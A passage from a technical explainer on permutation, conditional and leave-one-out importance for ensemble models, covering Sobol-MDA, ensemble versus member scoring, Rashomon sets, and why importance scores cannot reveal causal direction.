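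| Shuffled term | 5 | 1 |
| Shift term | 4 | 1 |
| Train/test and Breiman–Cutler limit | 10 | 2 |
| Ishwaran–Kogalur limit | 5 | 1 |

The unique terms are the leave-one-out scores given earlier. Shuffled temperature can take all four values on any day, so the predictions have a variance of 5. The shuffle raises the average weekday temperature from 1.5 to 2.5, which moves the average weekday prediction by 2. The average weekend prediction moves by 2 in the opposite direction, so the shift term is 4.

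If the inputs are independent, the shift term is zero and the shuffled term equals the unique term. The train/test and Breiman–Cutler scores then converge to twice the leave-one-out importance, and the Ishwaran–Kogalur score converges to the leave-one-out importance. All three scores therefore rank the inputs in the same order.

The rankings also agree if the inputs are correlated but their effects add up, as on the four days. The Ishwaran–Kogalur limit is then half the limit that the other two versions share. The versions can rank inputs differently only when the inputs are both correlated and interacting.

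Bénard and colleagues give an example with both. The target is $1.5X_1X_2$ plus noise when $X_3$ is positive, and $X_4X_5$ plus noise when it is negative. All five inputs have mean zero and variance 1. The correlation is 0.9 between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and 0.6 between $X_4$ and $X_5$. Because $X_1$ and $X_2$ usually have the same sign, their product is usually positive. Shuffling $X_1$ makes the product zero on average, which creates a large shift term. By the paper's formulas, this term makes up about two thirds of the train/test and Breiman–Cutler limit for $X_1$, and the unique term makes up about 5%.

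This reverses part of the ranking. Removing $X_4$ would leave another 10% of the target's variance unexplained, and removing $X_1$ only 7%, because $X_2$ is a good substitute for $X_1$. But in a forest of 300 trees trained on 3,000 cases, the rescaled Breiman–Cutler score was 0.24 for $X_1$ and 0.10 for $X_4$, and the Ishwaran–Kogalur scores were 0.29 and 0.14. An analyst who used either score to drop the least useful input would probably drop the wrong one.

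### The Sobol-MDA

Bénard and colleagues propose a replacement, the Sobol-MDA, that measures only the unique term. It ignores the trained trees' splits on the input being scored, rather than shuffling that input's values. When a training or out-of-bag case reaches one of those splits, the algorithm sends it down both branches, so the case can end up in several leaves. The algorithm then predicts each out-of-bag case from the average outcome of the training cases that reached the same set of leaves.

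These predictions approximate those of a forest grown without the input. The Sobol-MDA is the resulting rise in the forest's out-of-bag squared error, divided by the variance of the target. It converges to leave-one-out importance as a share of that variance, even when inputs are correlated and interact. For the four days, where demand has a variance of 10, the shares would be 0.1 for temperature and 0 for the weekend flag. The proof requires slightly changing how the forest chooses its splits and keeping the number of leaves per tree small relative to the amount of data.

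Because the forest stays the same, computing time does not depend on the number of inputs. The time to retrain a forest without each input in turn grows with the square of that number.

In the example with interactions, the Sobol-MDA gave $X_4$ a score of 0.08 and $X_1$ 0.05, which is the correct order. A harder test had 200 inputs in five groups of 40. Inputs in the same group had a correlation of 0.8, and only one input in each group affected the target. With 1,000 cases, the Sobol-MDA ranked the five relevant inputs in the top five places 90% of the time. Ishwaran–Kogalur did so 33% of the time, and Breiman–Cutler never did. A method that retrained the forest without each input in turn also never did, and Bénard and colleagues attribute its failure to the way it repeatedly splits the data.

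The effects in this test are additive, so all the versions would find the right inputs with unlimited data. The gap between Ishwaran–Kogalur and Breiman–Cutler is therefore a small-sample effect, which Bénard and colleagues attribute to using the forest's error instead of the error of single trees. They also repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring input from real data and retrained the forest. On ozone and HIV data, the methods ranked in the same order as in the test, with the Sobol-MDA keeping the error lowest and Ishwaran–Kogalur doing better than Breiman–Cutler. On prostate cancer data, the Sobol-MDA brought no significant improvement.

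They recommend either out-of-bag version over train/test, because setting aside a test set leaves less data for training. This advice is reasonable for independent cases but risky for time series, because a tree's out-of-bag days are scattered among the days it trained on. Only the train/test version can use a later test period.

### The case for scoring the combined model

The difference between the methods matters more for leave-one-out importance. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) argues that analysts should compute it from the combined model instead of averaging the members' scores.

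Their argument uses a model's **excess risk**, the difference between its expected error and that of the best possible model. Leave-one-out importance would be exact if the models with and without the input were both the best possible. With real models, the estimate is off by the excess risk of the model without the input minus that of the model with it, plus noise that shrinks as the data grow.

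Averaging ten members' predictions reduces the excess risk, whereas averaging their scores reduces only the noise and leaves each score with the excess risk of a single member. For squared error and other convex measures, the average prediction's expected error is no higher than the members' average expected error. The argument assumes only that the model's losses approach those of the best possible model as the data grow, and that those losses have a finite variance. Earlier theory required models to improve faster than neural networks and random forests probably do when there are many inputs.

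Paillard and colleagues also estimate the size of the gain for $B$ members whose outputs have a correlation of $\rho$. Under squared error, and apart from noise,

$$\text{error of the ensemble's score} = \Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{B}\Big)\times\text{error of the average member score}.$$

With ten members and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, so scoring the ensemble removes almost half the error. With a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 0.91, so it removes little. The formula assumes that all members have the same systematic error, or bias. It also assumes that the squared biases of the full and reduced models cancel, which is a strong assumption because a model without an important input may well have a different bias.

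The simulations support the argument for leave-one-out importance. Paillard and colleagues used three standard test functions with 20 inputs, many of them irrelevant, and added as much noise as signal. They estimated the true importances from 100,000 cases. With both random forests and neural networks, the combined model's scores were closer to these estimates and better at separating relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. The average of the members' scores sometimes varied less from sample to sample, but its bias made it less accurate overall. The combined model's scores were also better with 100 inputs and with a pretrained model for tabular data.

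They also used real gene data from 572 breast cancer patients. Ten of the 50 genes were known drivers of the cancer subtypes, and the researchers shuffled the other 40 across patients to make them uninformative. Ensembles of ten models recovered the drivers more quickly when the scores came from the combined model.

In their largest application, they predicted body mass index from 2,922 blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study. They kept the 50 proteins with the strongest linear association and trained ten boosted-tree models with different settings. The ensemble accounted for 62% of the variation in body mass index, compared with an average of 54% for its members. Proteins with well-known links to body fat, such as leptin, stood out under both ways of scoring. IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2 stood out only in the combined model, and their error bars largely overlapped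 zero in the averaged scores. Both proteins have a plausible biological role, but nobody knows the true importances, so this is weaker evidence than the simulations.

The advantage almost disappears for permutation importance, because it uses the same model before and after the shuffle and most of the excess risk cancels. When Paillard and colleagues repeated their benchmark with permutation scores, the ensembles still predicted much better than their members, but the improvement in the importance scores was "barely visible". Conditional importance behaves similarly, for the same reason.

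That result may not hold for strongly correlated inputs. The theory again assumes that the data cover every combination of input values, and the inputs to the three test functions had correlations of at most 0.3. In the example with identical inputs, the choice of method changed the permutation score by a factor of two.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even if the combined model gives the better single number, the members' scores are also worth keeping because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. This is known as the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

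With two identical inputs that both equal the target, the model $ax_1+(1-a)x_2$ is perfect for any value of $a$. Its permutation score for $x_1$ is $2a^2$, which is 0 if the model ignores $x_1$, 2 if it uses only $x_1$, and 0.5 for an equal mix of the two. The members' scores of 2 and 0 show that the data do not determine how important $x_1$ is, whereas an analyst who sees only the ensemble's 0.5 might conclude that $x_1$ is moderately important.

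Breiman suggested that combining many good models could remove this ambiguity. Fisher and colleagues reply that many different ensembles may also fit the data well, so combining models may only move the ambiguity from single models to ensembles. In the example, changing the members' weights changes $a$, and therefore the score, without affecting accuracy.

**Model class reliance** is the range of importance scores an input receives across models that perform about equally well. The analyst chooses a class of models, such as all linear models, and a margin $\epsilon$. The range runs from the lowest to the highest score among all models in the class whose error is within $\epsilon$ of a reference model's. If even the highest score is low, no good model in the class relies much on the input, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. Every good model in the class depends on the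 input when the lowest score is high.

A range can also help when outsiders cannot run a company's model. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts to predict reoffending. They considered a flexible class of models that could reproduce its scores fairly accurately, and found that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. The conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one accurate model in the class relies on those inputs as much as COMPAS does.

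The range can be very unstable in small data sets. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 samples, with replacement, from a simulated data set of 124 cases. The number of good decision trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand across the samples. For one input, the range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, suggesting that some good models don't rely on it, but 0.33 to 0.36 in another, suggesting that every good model does.

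Their method keeps the whole distribution of scores, not just the lowest and highest. For each resample, it finds every model in the class that is nearly as good as the best, scores the input in each, and records the share of models in which the score falls below any given value. It then averages these shares over the resamples. An input that matters in most good models across most resamples will have nearly all of its distribution above zero. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), the method works with almost any importance measure and gives much more stable results than a single model.

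In simulations with known answers, Donnelly and colleagues built an interval for each input from one training set and compared it with the true model's importance in 500 new data sets. Their intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, while each competing method missed it almost every time for at least one input. They then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV in infected cells. The top gene, LINC00486, which researchers had not previously connected with HIV, had a 78.4% probability of positive importance across good models and resamples. Model class reliance could not have singled it out, because its range for this gene included zero in 96.2% of resamples.

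The method's main limitation is that it must find every good model in the class. In 2023, this was possible for small decision trees, linear models and closely related models, but not for large forests or neural networks. The members of an ordinary ensemble are a poor substitute for the full set because they are only the models that someone happened to train. Even if their scores agree, other equally good models could give different scores.

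Paillard and colleagues criticise this line of work for averaging scores from individual models when the combined model would be more accurate. The criticism is fair if the goal is a single estimate of importance. But their experiments do not show that an analyst should discard the spread of the members' scores, since even a better average does not measure how much the models disagree.

### Mixtures of unlike forecasters

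Much of this research is on ensembles of similar models, such as trees grown by the same algorithm, but many forecasting ensembles combine different kinds of models and weight them unequally.

The formula for disagreement also holds on shuffled data, for any members under squared error, if the forecasts are combined in a weighted sum with weights that add up to one. The analyst has to give every member the same shuffled data and keep the weights fixed. The formula does not hold for a median or for a model that combines the members' forecasts nonlinearly, but the analyst can still shuffle the input and measure the error of the final forecast.

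Unequal weights can make a member's reliance on an input hard to see in the ensemble's score. Suppose only one member uses the input, and the ensemble's errors are unrelated to it. Shuffling the input then changes the ensemble's forecasts by the change in that member's forecasts times its weight. Since the score depends on the square of the ensemble's change, a weight of 0.2 means that only 4% of the member's average squared change reaches the score. The low score is correct, because the combined forecast barely depends on the input. But if the member's weight later rises to 0.6, the figure rises to 36%.

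The theorems of Bénard and colleagues do not carry over to a mixture of different models, because the theorems describe forests whose trees all converge to the same function. A seasonal average and a neural network generally won't. The Sobol-MDA also requires trees, so for a mixture the analyst would have to use conditional importance or retrain the members without the input.

Paillard and colleagues' argument partly carries over. A weighted average with no negative weights still has an expected squared error no higher than the weighted average of its members' errors. However, its error can be higher than the best member's, and that member alone might then give a better estimate of leave-one-out importance. The paper's formula for the gain from averaging does not apply, because different kinds of forecasters have different biases. Retraining also requires deciding whether to relearn the weights,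 a choice that does not arise with a simple average. If they are relearned, weight can shift from members that used the input to members that never did, and the score then measures how well the whole system adapts to losing the input.

Permutation importance avoids this problem because it requires no retraining. The analyst already has to run every member on the shuffled data to get the combined forecast, so the only extra work in reporting the members' scores next to the ensemble's is computing each member's error.

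## Why the score is the same whichever way causation runs

A permutation score depends only on the trained model and the joint distribution of the data, meaning how often each combination of input and target values occurs. This is true whether an analyst scores an ensemble as a whole or member by member. The formula for the score has no term for causal direction, and the model adds no causal information because it was trained only on a sample from a joint distribution.

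The argument then takes three steps.

1. The model and the joint distribution fix the score.
2. Different causal graphs can produce the same joint distribution, and so the same trained models.
3. Those graphs therefore give the same score.

If two causal graphs produce the same joint distribution, any particular data set is equally likely under both, and so is any list of importance scores computed from it. This holds whether the model is a one-line formula or an ensemble of a thousand trees. More data, a more accurate ensemble or closer agreement among its members therefore cannot show which graph is correct.

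### Two variables and three causal graphs

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are standard normal variables (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1) and have a correlation of 0.8. At least three causal graphs could produce this correlation.

- $X$ causes $Y$, with $Y = 0.8X$ plus independent noise of variance 0.36.
- $Y$ causes $X$, with $X = 0.8Y$ plus independent noise of variance 0.36.
- A common cause $C$, also standard normal, drives both. Each equals $\sqrt{0.8}\,C$ plus its own independent noise of variance 0.2.

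In all three cases $X$ and $Y$ are jointly normal with the same means, variances and correlation. These determine the whole joint distribution, so the three distributions are identical.

Whichever graph is true, the best forecast of $Y$ is $0.8X$, with a mean squared error of 0.36. Shuffling $X$ makes the forecast unrelated to $Y$, so the error becomes the variance of $Y$ plus the variance of the forecast, $1 + 0.64 = 1.64$. The score is the increase in error, $1.64 - 0.36 = 1.28$, which matches the short formula for linear models, $2 \times 0.8^2 \times 1$.

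| Causal graph | Error before shuffling | Error after shuffling | Score of $X$ | Average $Y$ if someone sets $X$ to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X \to Y$ | 0.36 | 1.64 | 1.28 | 1.6 |
| $Y \to X$ | 0.36 | 1.64 | 1.28 | 0 |
| $X \leftarrow C \to Y$ | 0.36 | 1.64 | 1.28 | 0 |

Only the last column differs, and an analyst can't calculate it from observations of $X$ and $Y$ alone. Swapping the two variables doesn't help either, because the forecast of $X$ from $Y$ is $0.8Y$, and $Y$ then scores 1.28.

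*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives an everyday example of the second graph. Suppose the hours a student works determine the grade. A teacher who sees only the grades can estimate the hours by regressing hours on grades, and in that model the grade would have a high permutation score. But if the teacher adds a few points to a grade, the hours the student worked will not change.

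Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give a precise definition of what is missing. They call an input **causally null** if setting it to any value would leave the distribution of the target the same:

$$P\big(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X_j=x)\big)=P\big(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X_j=x')\big)\quad\text{for all } x, x'.$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(X_j=x)$, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention that sets the input $X_j$ to $x$. An input is causally irrelevant if such interventions don't change the target's distribution. This differs from four other kinds of irrelevance: the input may have no association with the target on its own, it may have none given the other inputs, the best model of a given type may predict as well without it, or the model's output may not depend on it.

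In one of their examples, six inputs are noisy readings of hidden variables that drive the target. All six are causally null, but each is relevant in all four of the other ways. The common-cause graph in the table is a small version of this, in which $X$ is causally null but accounts for 64% of the variance of $Y$.

### Effects of the target, and other causes of those effects

With more inputs, a good forecaster can rely on variables that no one would suspect of causing the target. Suppose a household and its neighbour share an electricity meter. Let $Y$ be the household's use and $Z$ the neighbour's, each measured as a deviation from its average. They are independent standard normal variables, and the meter shows their sum, $S = Y + Z$.

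An analyst who has $S$ and $Z$ can calculate $Y$ exactly as $S - Z$. Both coefficients have a magnitude of 1, and the variance is 2 for $S$ and 1 for $Z$, so $S$ scores 4 and $Z$ scores 2. Neither $S$ nor $Z$ causes $Y$. If the neighbour switches off a heater, $Z$ and $S$ both fall and the household's use stays the same. $Z$ is not even associated with $Y$, but the model has to subtract it from the meter reading to remove the neighbour's share.

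The causal graph is $Y \to S \leftarrow Z$. A variable with two arrows pointing into it, like $S$, is a **collider**, and knowing its value makes its causes informative about each other. If the meter reading is high and the neighbour used little, the household must have used a lot.

An input like $Z$ is called a suppressor variable, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes the same graph. Other explanation methods also have this problem. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested many popular methods on simulated data with a known answer and found that they performed poorly when suppressors were present.

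The same difficulty arises in brain research, where researchers often train a model to work out from brain activity which stimulus a person saw or heard, then permute one feature of that activity to see whether accuracy falls. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) point out in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* that accuracy can fall even if the permuted feature doesn't respond to the stimulus. If the stimulus and signal 2 both affect signal 1, then signal 2 has the same role as the neighbour's electricity use, because it helps the model separate the stimulus's effect on signal 1 from other influences.

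In general, the smallest set of inputs that allows the best possible prediction is the target's **Markov boundary**. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, set out the theorem that, under **faithfulness**, this set consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data follows from the causal graph, not from numerical coincidence. A forecaster with access to all these variables does best by using them all. Algorithms that search for the Markov boundary do not separate direct causes from direct effects, as *Using Markov Boundary Approach for Interpretable and Generalizable Feature Selection* (2023) notes.

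Effects can have higher permutation scores than causes. In the five-input simulation by Molnar and colleagues, all the coefficients were about equal in magnitude, and only $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be causes of the target. The coefficients and the model's accuracy fit a graph in which $x_1$ also causes $x_2$, the target causes $x_4$ and $x_5$, and $x_3$ is another cause of $x_4$. Under that graph, the two causes would score about 0.2 and 0.4, and the two effects about 1.8 and 1.6. The scores would differ despite the similar coefficients because the effects have variance from the target in addition to their own.

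An input that is neither a cause nor an effect of the target can also score higher than the target's causes. Ma and Tourani consider a target $T = A + B + C$ plus noise and such an input, $S = A + B + C$ plus separate noise, where $A$, $B$, $C$ and the two noise terms each have a variance of 4. They calculate Shapley values, which average an input's contribution to accuracy over all subsets of the other inputs. $S$ gets 0.26 and each of the three causes gets 0.16.

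Permutation importance handles this case correctly if the model has all four inputs. The best model is then $A+B+C$, so each cause scores 8 and $S$ scores 0. But if nobody measured $A$, the best model becomes $0.5B + 0.5C + 0.5S$, because $S$ contains the only available evidence about $A$. $B$ and $C$ each drop from 8 to 2, and $S$ rises from 0 to 8, even though the causal effects of $B$ and $C$ have not changed.

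### Conditional and leave-one-out importance

Conditional and leave-one-out importance cannot establish causal direction either. They too depend only on trained models and the joint distribution, so the same three-step argument applies to them. When $X$ is the only input, there is nothing to condition on, so its conditional score equals its permutation score of 1.28 under all three graphs. Its leave-one-out score is also the same under all three, at $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$.

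In the meter example they shrink the scores without changing the verdict.

| Measure | Meter reading $S$ | Neighbour's use $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional importance | 2 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out importance | 1 | 0.5 |

$Z$ scores 0.5 because the best forecast of $Y$ without it is half the meter reading, and that forecast has a mean squared error of 0.5. Both alternatives are right here as measures of association given the other inputs, since $Z$ does add information about $Y$ once $S$ is known. But that association arises only because the model also uses $S$, and a simple test of $Z$ and $Y$ on their own would correctly find no association.

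In the example with the missing cause, the non-cause $S$ still ranks first, with a leave-one-out score of 2 compared with 0.67 for the true cause $B$.

Leave-one-out and conditional importance can also give a true cause a score of zero. Raskutti and colleagues use the chain $X \to M \to Y$, in which $X$ affects $Y$ only through $M$, so adding $X$ to a model that already includes $M$ does not improve its predictions. For example, rain wets the road, which lengthens braking distance. If a model includes an exact measurement of the water on the road, rain would score zero on both measures, and on ordinary permutation importance too if the model did not use it, even though stopping the rain would shorten braking distances.

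### What shuffling does show about the forecast

A good objection to this argument is that shuffling is a randomised experiment. The analyst sets the model's input to a value chosen at random and records the output, so if the forecasts change, the input caused the change.

The reply is correct as a claim about the model. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, formalise it by adding the forecast to the causal graph as another variable, with the trained model as the equation that produces it. Each input the model uses then has an arrow to the forecast. In the two-variable example, all three graphs include the arrow from $X$ to the forecast. They differ in the causal connection between $X$ and $Y$, which shuffling the column does not affect.

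In the teacher's model, altering a recorded grade does change the estimated hours of study. For some purposes, this effect of an input on the forecast is the one that matters. If a temperature sensor starts sending scrambled readings, the permutation score estimates how much accuracy the forecaster will lose. It also identifies the inputs that someone trying to manipulate the forecast would most want to falsify.

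Changing $X$ in the world differs from permuting its recorded values, because $Y$ may change too. Suppose someone randomises the real $X$, drawing each value from the same standard normal distribution, and the forecaster still predicts $0.8X$.

| Causal graph | Rise in error when the analyst shuffles the column | Rise in error when someone randomises the real $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X \to Y$ | 1.28 | 0 |
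| $Y \to X$ | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| $X \leftarrow C \to Y$ | 1.28 | 1.28 |

If $X$ causes $Y$, setting $X$ to a new value changes $Y$ accordingly, and the forecast stays as accurate as before. The forecast fails only when $X$ does not cause $Y$. In this example, the permutation score therefore correctly predicts the loss of accuracy from a real intervention only in the two cases where $X$ has no effect on $Y$.

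Even a claim about the model needs care when inputs affect one another, because the model's response to one input with the others held fixed can differ from its response once the others have adjusted. Loftus and colleagues simulated parental income $P$, school funding $F = 2P^3$ plus noise, and graduates' starting salaries $F - P^2$ plus noise. With funding held fixed, higher parental income lowers salaries. But the forecasts of a random forest trained on the data rose with income when funding stayed the same, probably because income and funding move together and the forest used income partly as a stand-in for funding. An accurate description of the forest would therefore give the wrong sign for the real effect.

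Loftus and colleagues follow such knock-on changes by supplying a causal model of the inputs and plotting how the forecast moves as the changes pass through that model. Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017), in *Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction*, similarly look for the input with the largest total effect on the prediction. These methods can work out how the forecast would change if someone changed an input in the world, but only if the causal model is right. Even then, they describe the effect on the forecast, not on the outcome.

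### Partial dependence and the back-door conditions

Zhao and Hastie found one route from a black-box model to a causal effect on the outcome itself. It uses the **partial dependence plot**, which shows the model's average prediction as one input varies. To compute a point on the plot, the analyst sets the input to $x$ in every case, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the predictions:

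$$\mathrm{PD}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x, X_{-j})\big].$$

Pearl had published a formula of the same form in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data. It is known as back-door adjustment:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X_j=x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid X_j=x, X_{-j}\big]\Big].$$

If the model's prediction is close to the true average of the target given the inputs, the right-hand sides match, and the plot estimates what would happen to the target if someone set the input to $x$. Pearl's formula is valid if the other inputs satisfy two conditions.

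- None of them is an effect, direct or indirect, of input $j$.
- Together they block every **back-door path**, which is any chain of arrows between the input and the target that has an arrow pointing into the input. A common cause creates such a path.

An input blocks a path if it lies in the middle of a chain or is the common cause in a fork. But a path through a collider is blocked until the model includes the collider or one of its effects, so adding inputs can open a path.

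The plot for $0.8X$ is a straight line with a slope of 0.8 under all three graphs. That slope is the causal effect only under the first, where no arrow points into $X$. Under the second, the arrow from $Y$ to $X$ is a back-door path, and under the third, the back-door path runs through $C$, which the model does not include. To know that the conditions hold, the analyst must already know that $Y$ does not cause $X$.

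In the meter example, the plot for $Z$ has a slope of −1, as though the household would use less electricity whenever its neighbour used more. The true effect is zero. The error comes from including $S$, which is an effect of $Z$ and so violates the first condition.

The reasoning behind the plots also applies to permutation importance, which likewise combines new values of one input with the existing values of the others. Under squared error and with the best possible model, the score is the average squared difference between the prediction for a case and the prediction for the same case with a random value of the input. If the back-door conditions hold and the data cover the necessary combinations of inputs, those predictions also equal the average outcomes under intervention, so the score measures the average squared effect of reassigning the input at random. The score is 1.28 under all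 three graphs, but the true average squared effect is 1.28 only under the first and zero under the other two.

Zhao and Hastie's examples show how much causal conclusions depend on judgement. Using data on 506 areas around Boston, they estimated the effect of air pollution on house prices with three tree ensembles. They assumed that pollution does not affect any of the other inputs, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that those inputs block every back-door path. Estimated prices barely changed until pollution reached a high level, where they dropped. They leave open whether pollution causes the drop or whether it comes from a common cause missing from the data.

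Adjusting for other inputs can greatly change an association. In the raw Boston data, houses further from the main employment centres tend to cost more, but the plot from a random forest falls with distance, mostly at short distances. Among 398 car models, slower acceleration goes with much better fuel economy, but most of that association disappears once the model accounts for weight, engine size and the other inputs. The small effect that remains differs in direction across the three ensembles.

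Loftus and colleagues write that "causal conclusions require causal assumptions". According to Zhao and Hastie, a causal reading requires an accurate model, enough knowledge of the causal graph to justify the back-door conditions, and a suitable plot. They regard the plots as a source of hypotheses, not a replacement for a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study.

### What can identify direction

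The two-variable example is an especially hard case. In other data, the joint distribution does contain evidence about causal direction, but permutation importance does not extract it. Several other methods do, under assumptions that the data cannot fully test. Knowing which variable came first can also help, but this has limits too.

In the meter example, $Y$ and $Z$ are independent, each is associated with $S$, and they become associated with each other once $S$ is known. If $S$ caused both, or lay on a chain between them, they would normally be associated even before $S$ was known. The pattern therefore suggests that $S$ causes neither. *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (2015) uses this kind of reasoning to resolve ambiguities in brain data. It assumes faithfulness and, in its examples, causal sufficiency, which means that no common cause is missing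 from the data.

A second graph for the meter data shows why the faithfulness assumption matters. Suppose that each one-unit increase in $Z$ raises $S$ by one unit and directly lowers $Y$ by one unit, while each one-unit increase in $S$ raises $Y$ by one unit. The two effects of $Z$ on $Y$ cancel exactly, so $Z$ and $Y$ are independent. With suitable noise in $S$, the joint distribution and the scores of 4 and 2 are the same as before, but $S$ is now a cause of $Y$. Faithfulness excludes this graph because the independence depends on an exact cancellation. Excluding it is reasonable for most natural processes but less so for thermostats or central banks, which are meant to cancel disturbances.

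The pattern of independences often determines the direction of only some of the arrows. Loftus and colleagues ran one such method, the PC algorithm, on measurements of cells from breast tumours. It found a link between cell size and cell shape but could not determine its direction, so they had to examine the results for more than one possible graph. With only two variables, the method can never determine the direction of a link, because $X \to Y$ and $Y \to X$ imply the same independences.

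If effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, data on just two variables can be enough to identify the causal direction. Shimizu and colleagues built on this idea in the linear non-Gaussian model they introduced in 2006. Suppose a coin toss sets $X$ to $-1$ or $1$, and $Y$ is $X$ plus a second, independent toss with the same two values. The best forecast of $Y$ is $X$, and its errors are $-1$ or $1$ with equal chances, whatever the value of $X$. In the reverse direction, the best forecast of $X$ is $Y/2$, and the size of its error depends on $Y$. The forecast is exactly right when $Y$ is $-2$ or $2$ and off by 1 when $Y$ is 0.

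The errors are independent of the input when the model predicts the effect from the cause, but depend on it when the model predicts the cause from the effect. Permutation importance does not detect this difference because it uses only the average size of the errors, not how they vary with the input. Divided by the variance of the target, the score is 1 in both directions.

**Non-linear effects with additive noise.** Curvature can also help identify the causal direction. If $Y$ is $X^2$ plus a little independent noise, the errors in forecasting $Y$ from $X$ have the same spread everywhere. In reverse, a large $Y$ could come from a large positive or a large negative $X$, so the errors in forecasting $X$ grow with $Y$. Except in special cases, only one direction has errors independent of the input. The main exception is a linear relationship between normal variables, where the errors $Y - 0.8X$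 and $X - 0.8Y$ are both independent of the variable used for the forecast.

Both methods assume that the noise is additive and independent of the cause, and their basic forms also assume no hidden common cause. The first assumption is doubtful in many forecasting problems. If electricity demand is less predictable on hot days, for example, the errors depend on temperature even in the true causal direction, and the method may reject both directions or choose the wrong one.

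Data from several places or periods can reveal causal direction if something changes the input without directly affecting the target. Suppose that in a second region the variance of $X$ is 4 instead of 1. If $X$ causes $Y$, the best forecast is still $0.8X$ and its error is still 0.36. If $Y$ causes $X$ and the extra variation is noise in $X$, the best forecast becomes $0.2X$ and its error rises to 0.84. A relationship that stays the same across regions is evidence that $X$ causes $Y$. In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into a method that searches for sets of inputs with a stable relationship to the target.

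The method depends on what changed between the settings. If the second region also had more noise in $Y$ itself, the forecast's error would rise even though $X$ was the cause. If nothing relevant changed, both graphs would look stable. Zhao and Hastie cite a practical example, a hospital model that predicted pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital's policy was to send them straight to intensive care. The association would not hold if that policy changed, but no one could tell this from data collected entirely under it.

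Randomising the input is the most direct way to find out whether it has an effect. Weichwald and colleagues start from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are associated, one causes the other or they have a common cause. If an experimenter chooses the stimulus at random, brain activity cannot have caused the choice, and nothing else can have caused both. So if the stimulus and a brain signal are associated, the stimulus must affect the signal.

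Raskutti and colleagues prove the corresponding result for importance. A randomised input is causally null exactly when it has no association with the target on its own. The proof also assumes that the randomisation can produce every value of interest, and that the outcome recorded for a value is the one that would result from setting the input to that value.

Their result applies to association on its own, so it does not automatically extend to the permutation score. Suppose an experimenter sets the neighbour's electricity use, $Z$, at random. $Z$ still has no effect on $Y$ and no association with it, but a model that includes the meter reading gives $Z$ a score of 2. A randomised input with a real effect can also score zero if the model includes the variable through which it acts. To read a causal effect from a randomised input's score, an analyst has to leave out of the model everything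 the input could have changed.

Randomisation together with patterns of independence can reveal more than either alone. Weichwald and colleagues recorded brain activity while people were instructed either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Because the instruction was randomised, all signals associated with it were its effects. Some of them, in areas such as the precuneus, gave no further information about the instruction once the other signals were known, which suggests that the instruction reached them only through other parts of the brain. Rhythms over the sensorimotor or visual areas appeared to be direct effects. Unlike the basic conclusion that the signals respond to the instruction, these finer conclusions again require faithfulness.

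Forecasters can seldom randomise the weather or the economy, but researchers in some fields can intervene on one input at a time, for example by switching off individual genes. Where no one can intervene, researchers can still simulate data from a known causal graph, such as one of customer renewals, and see how far a model's importance scores depart from the true effects.

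## Whether an input that comes earlier must be a cause

A forecaster's inputs come before the target, so the target cannot have caused them. But yesterday's $X$ can have a high importance score in a forecast of today's $Y$ without being a cause of $Y$.

When an input $X$ comes before the target value $Y$, time order rules out $Y \to X$ for those two values, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. In a time series, the target's own earlier values are always worth suspecting as a common cause. If last week's $Y$ affected both yesterday's $X$ and today's $Y$, then the target series affects the input series, even though every input came before the value it is used to predict.

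### A shock that reaches the input first

Suppose an unrecorded shock $S$, with mean 0 and variance 1, takes a fresh random value at every step. It reaches $X$ after one step and $Y$ after two:

$$X_t = S_{t-1}, \qquad Y_t = S_{t-2}.$$

If today's $Y$ equals yesterday's $X$ exactly, a model that repeats yesterday's $X$ makes no errors, and the short formula for linear models gives $X$ an importance score of 2. Even the whole history of $Y$ can't replace $X$ as a predictor, because each shock is new. Yet setting $X$ to a different value would not change $Y$.

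A storm moving east fills one town's rain gauge at noon and the next town's at one o'clock. The first gauge predicts the second very well, but pouring water into the first would not change the reading of the second. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, gives a medical example in which breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure. An analyst without breathing data may find that one of the two predicts the other, though neither affects the other in the example.

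Recording the shock $S$ would solve the problem, provided $X$ also has a little noise of its own, so that the two inputs are not interchangeable. The best model would then use only $S$, and the score of $X$ would fall to zero.

If nobody can record the shock, a forecaster should keep $X$. *Causal Local States* (2026) makes the general point that a link from a hidden common cause is spurious but can still carry usable predictive information. Methods that search for causes try to remove such links, which can make forecasts worse.

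### An input that follows the target

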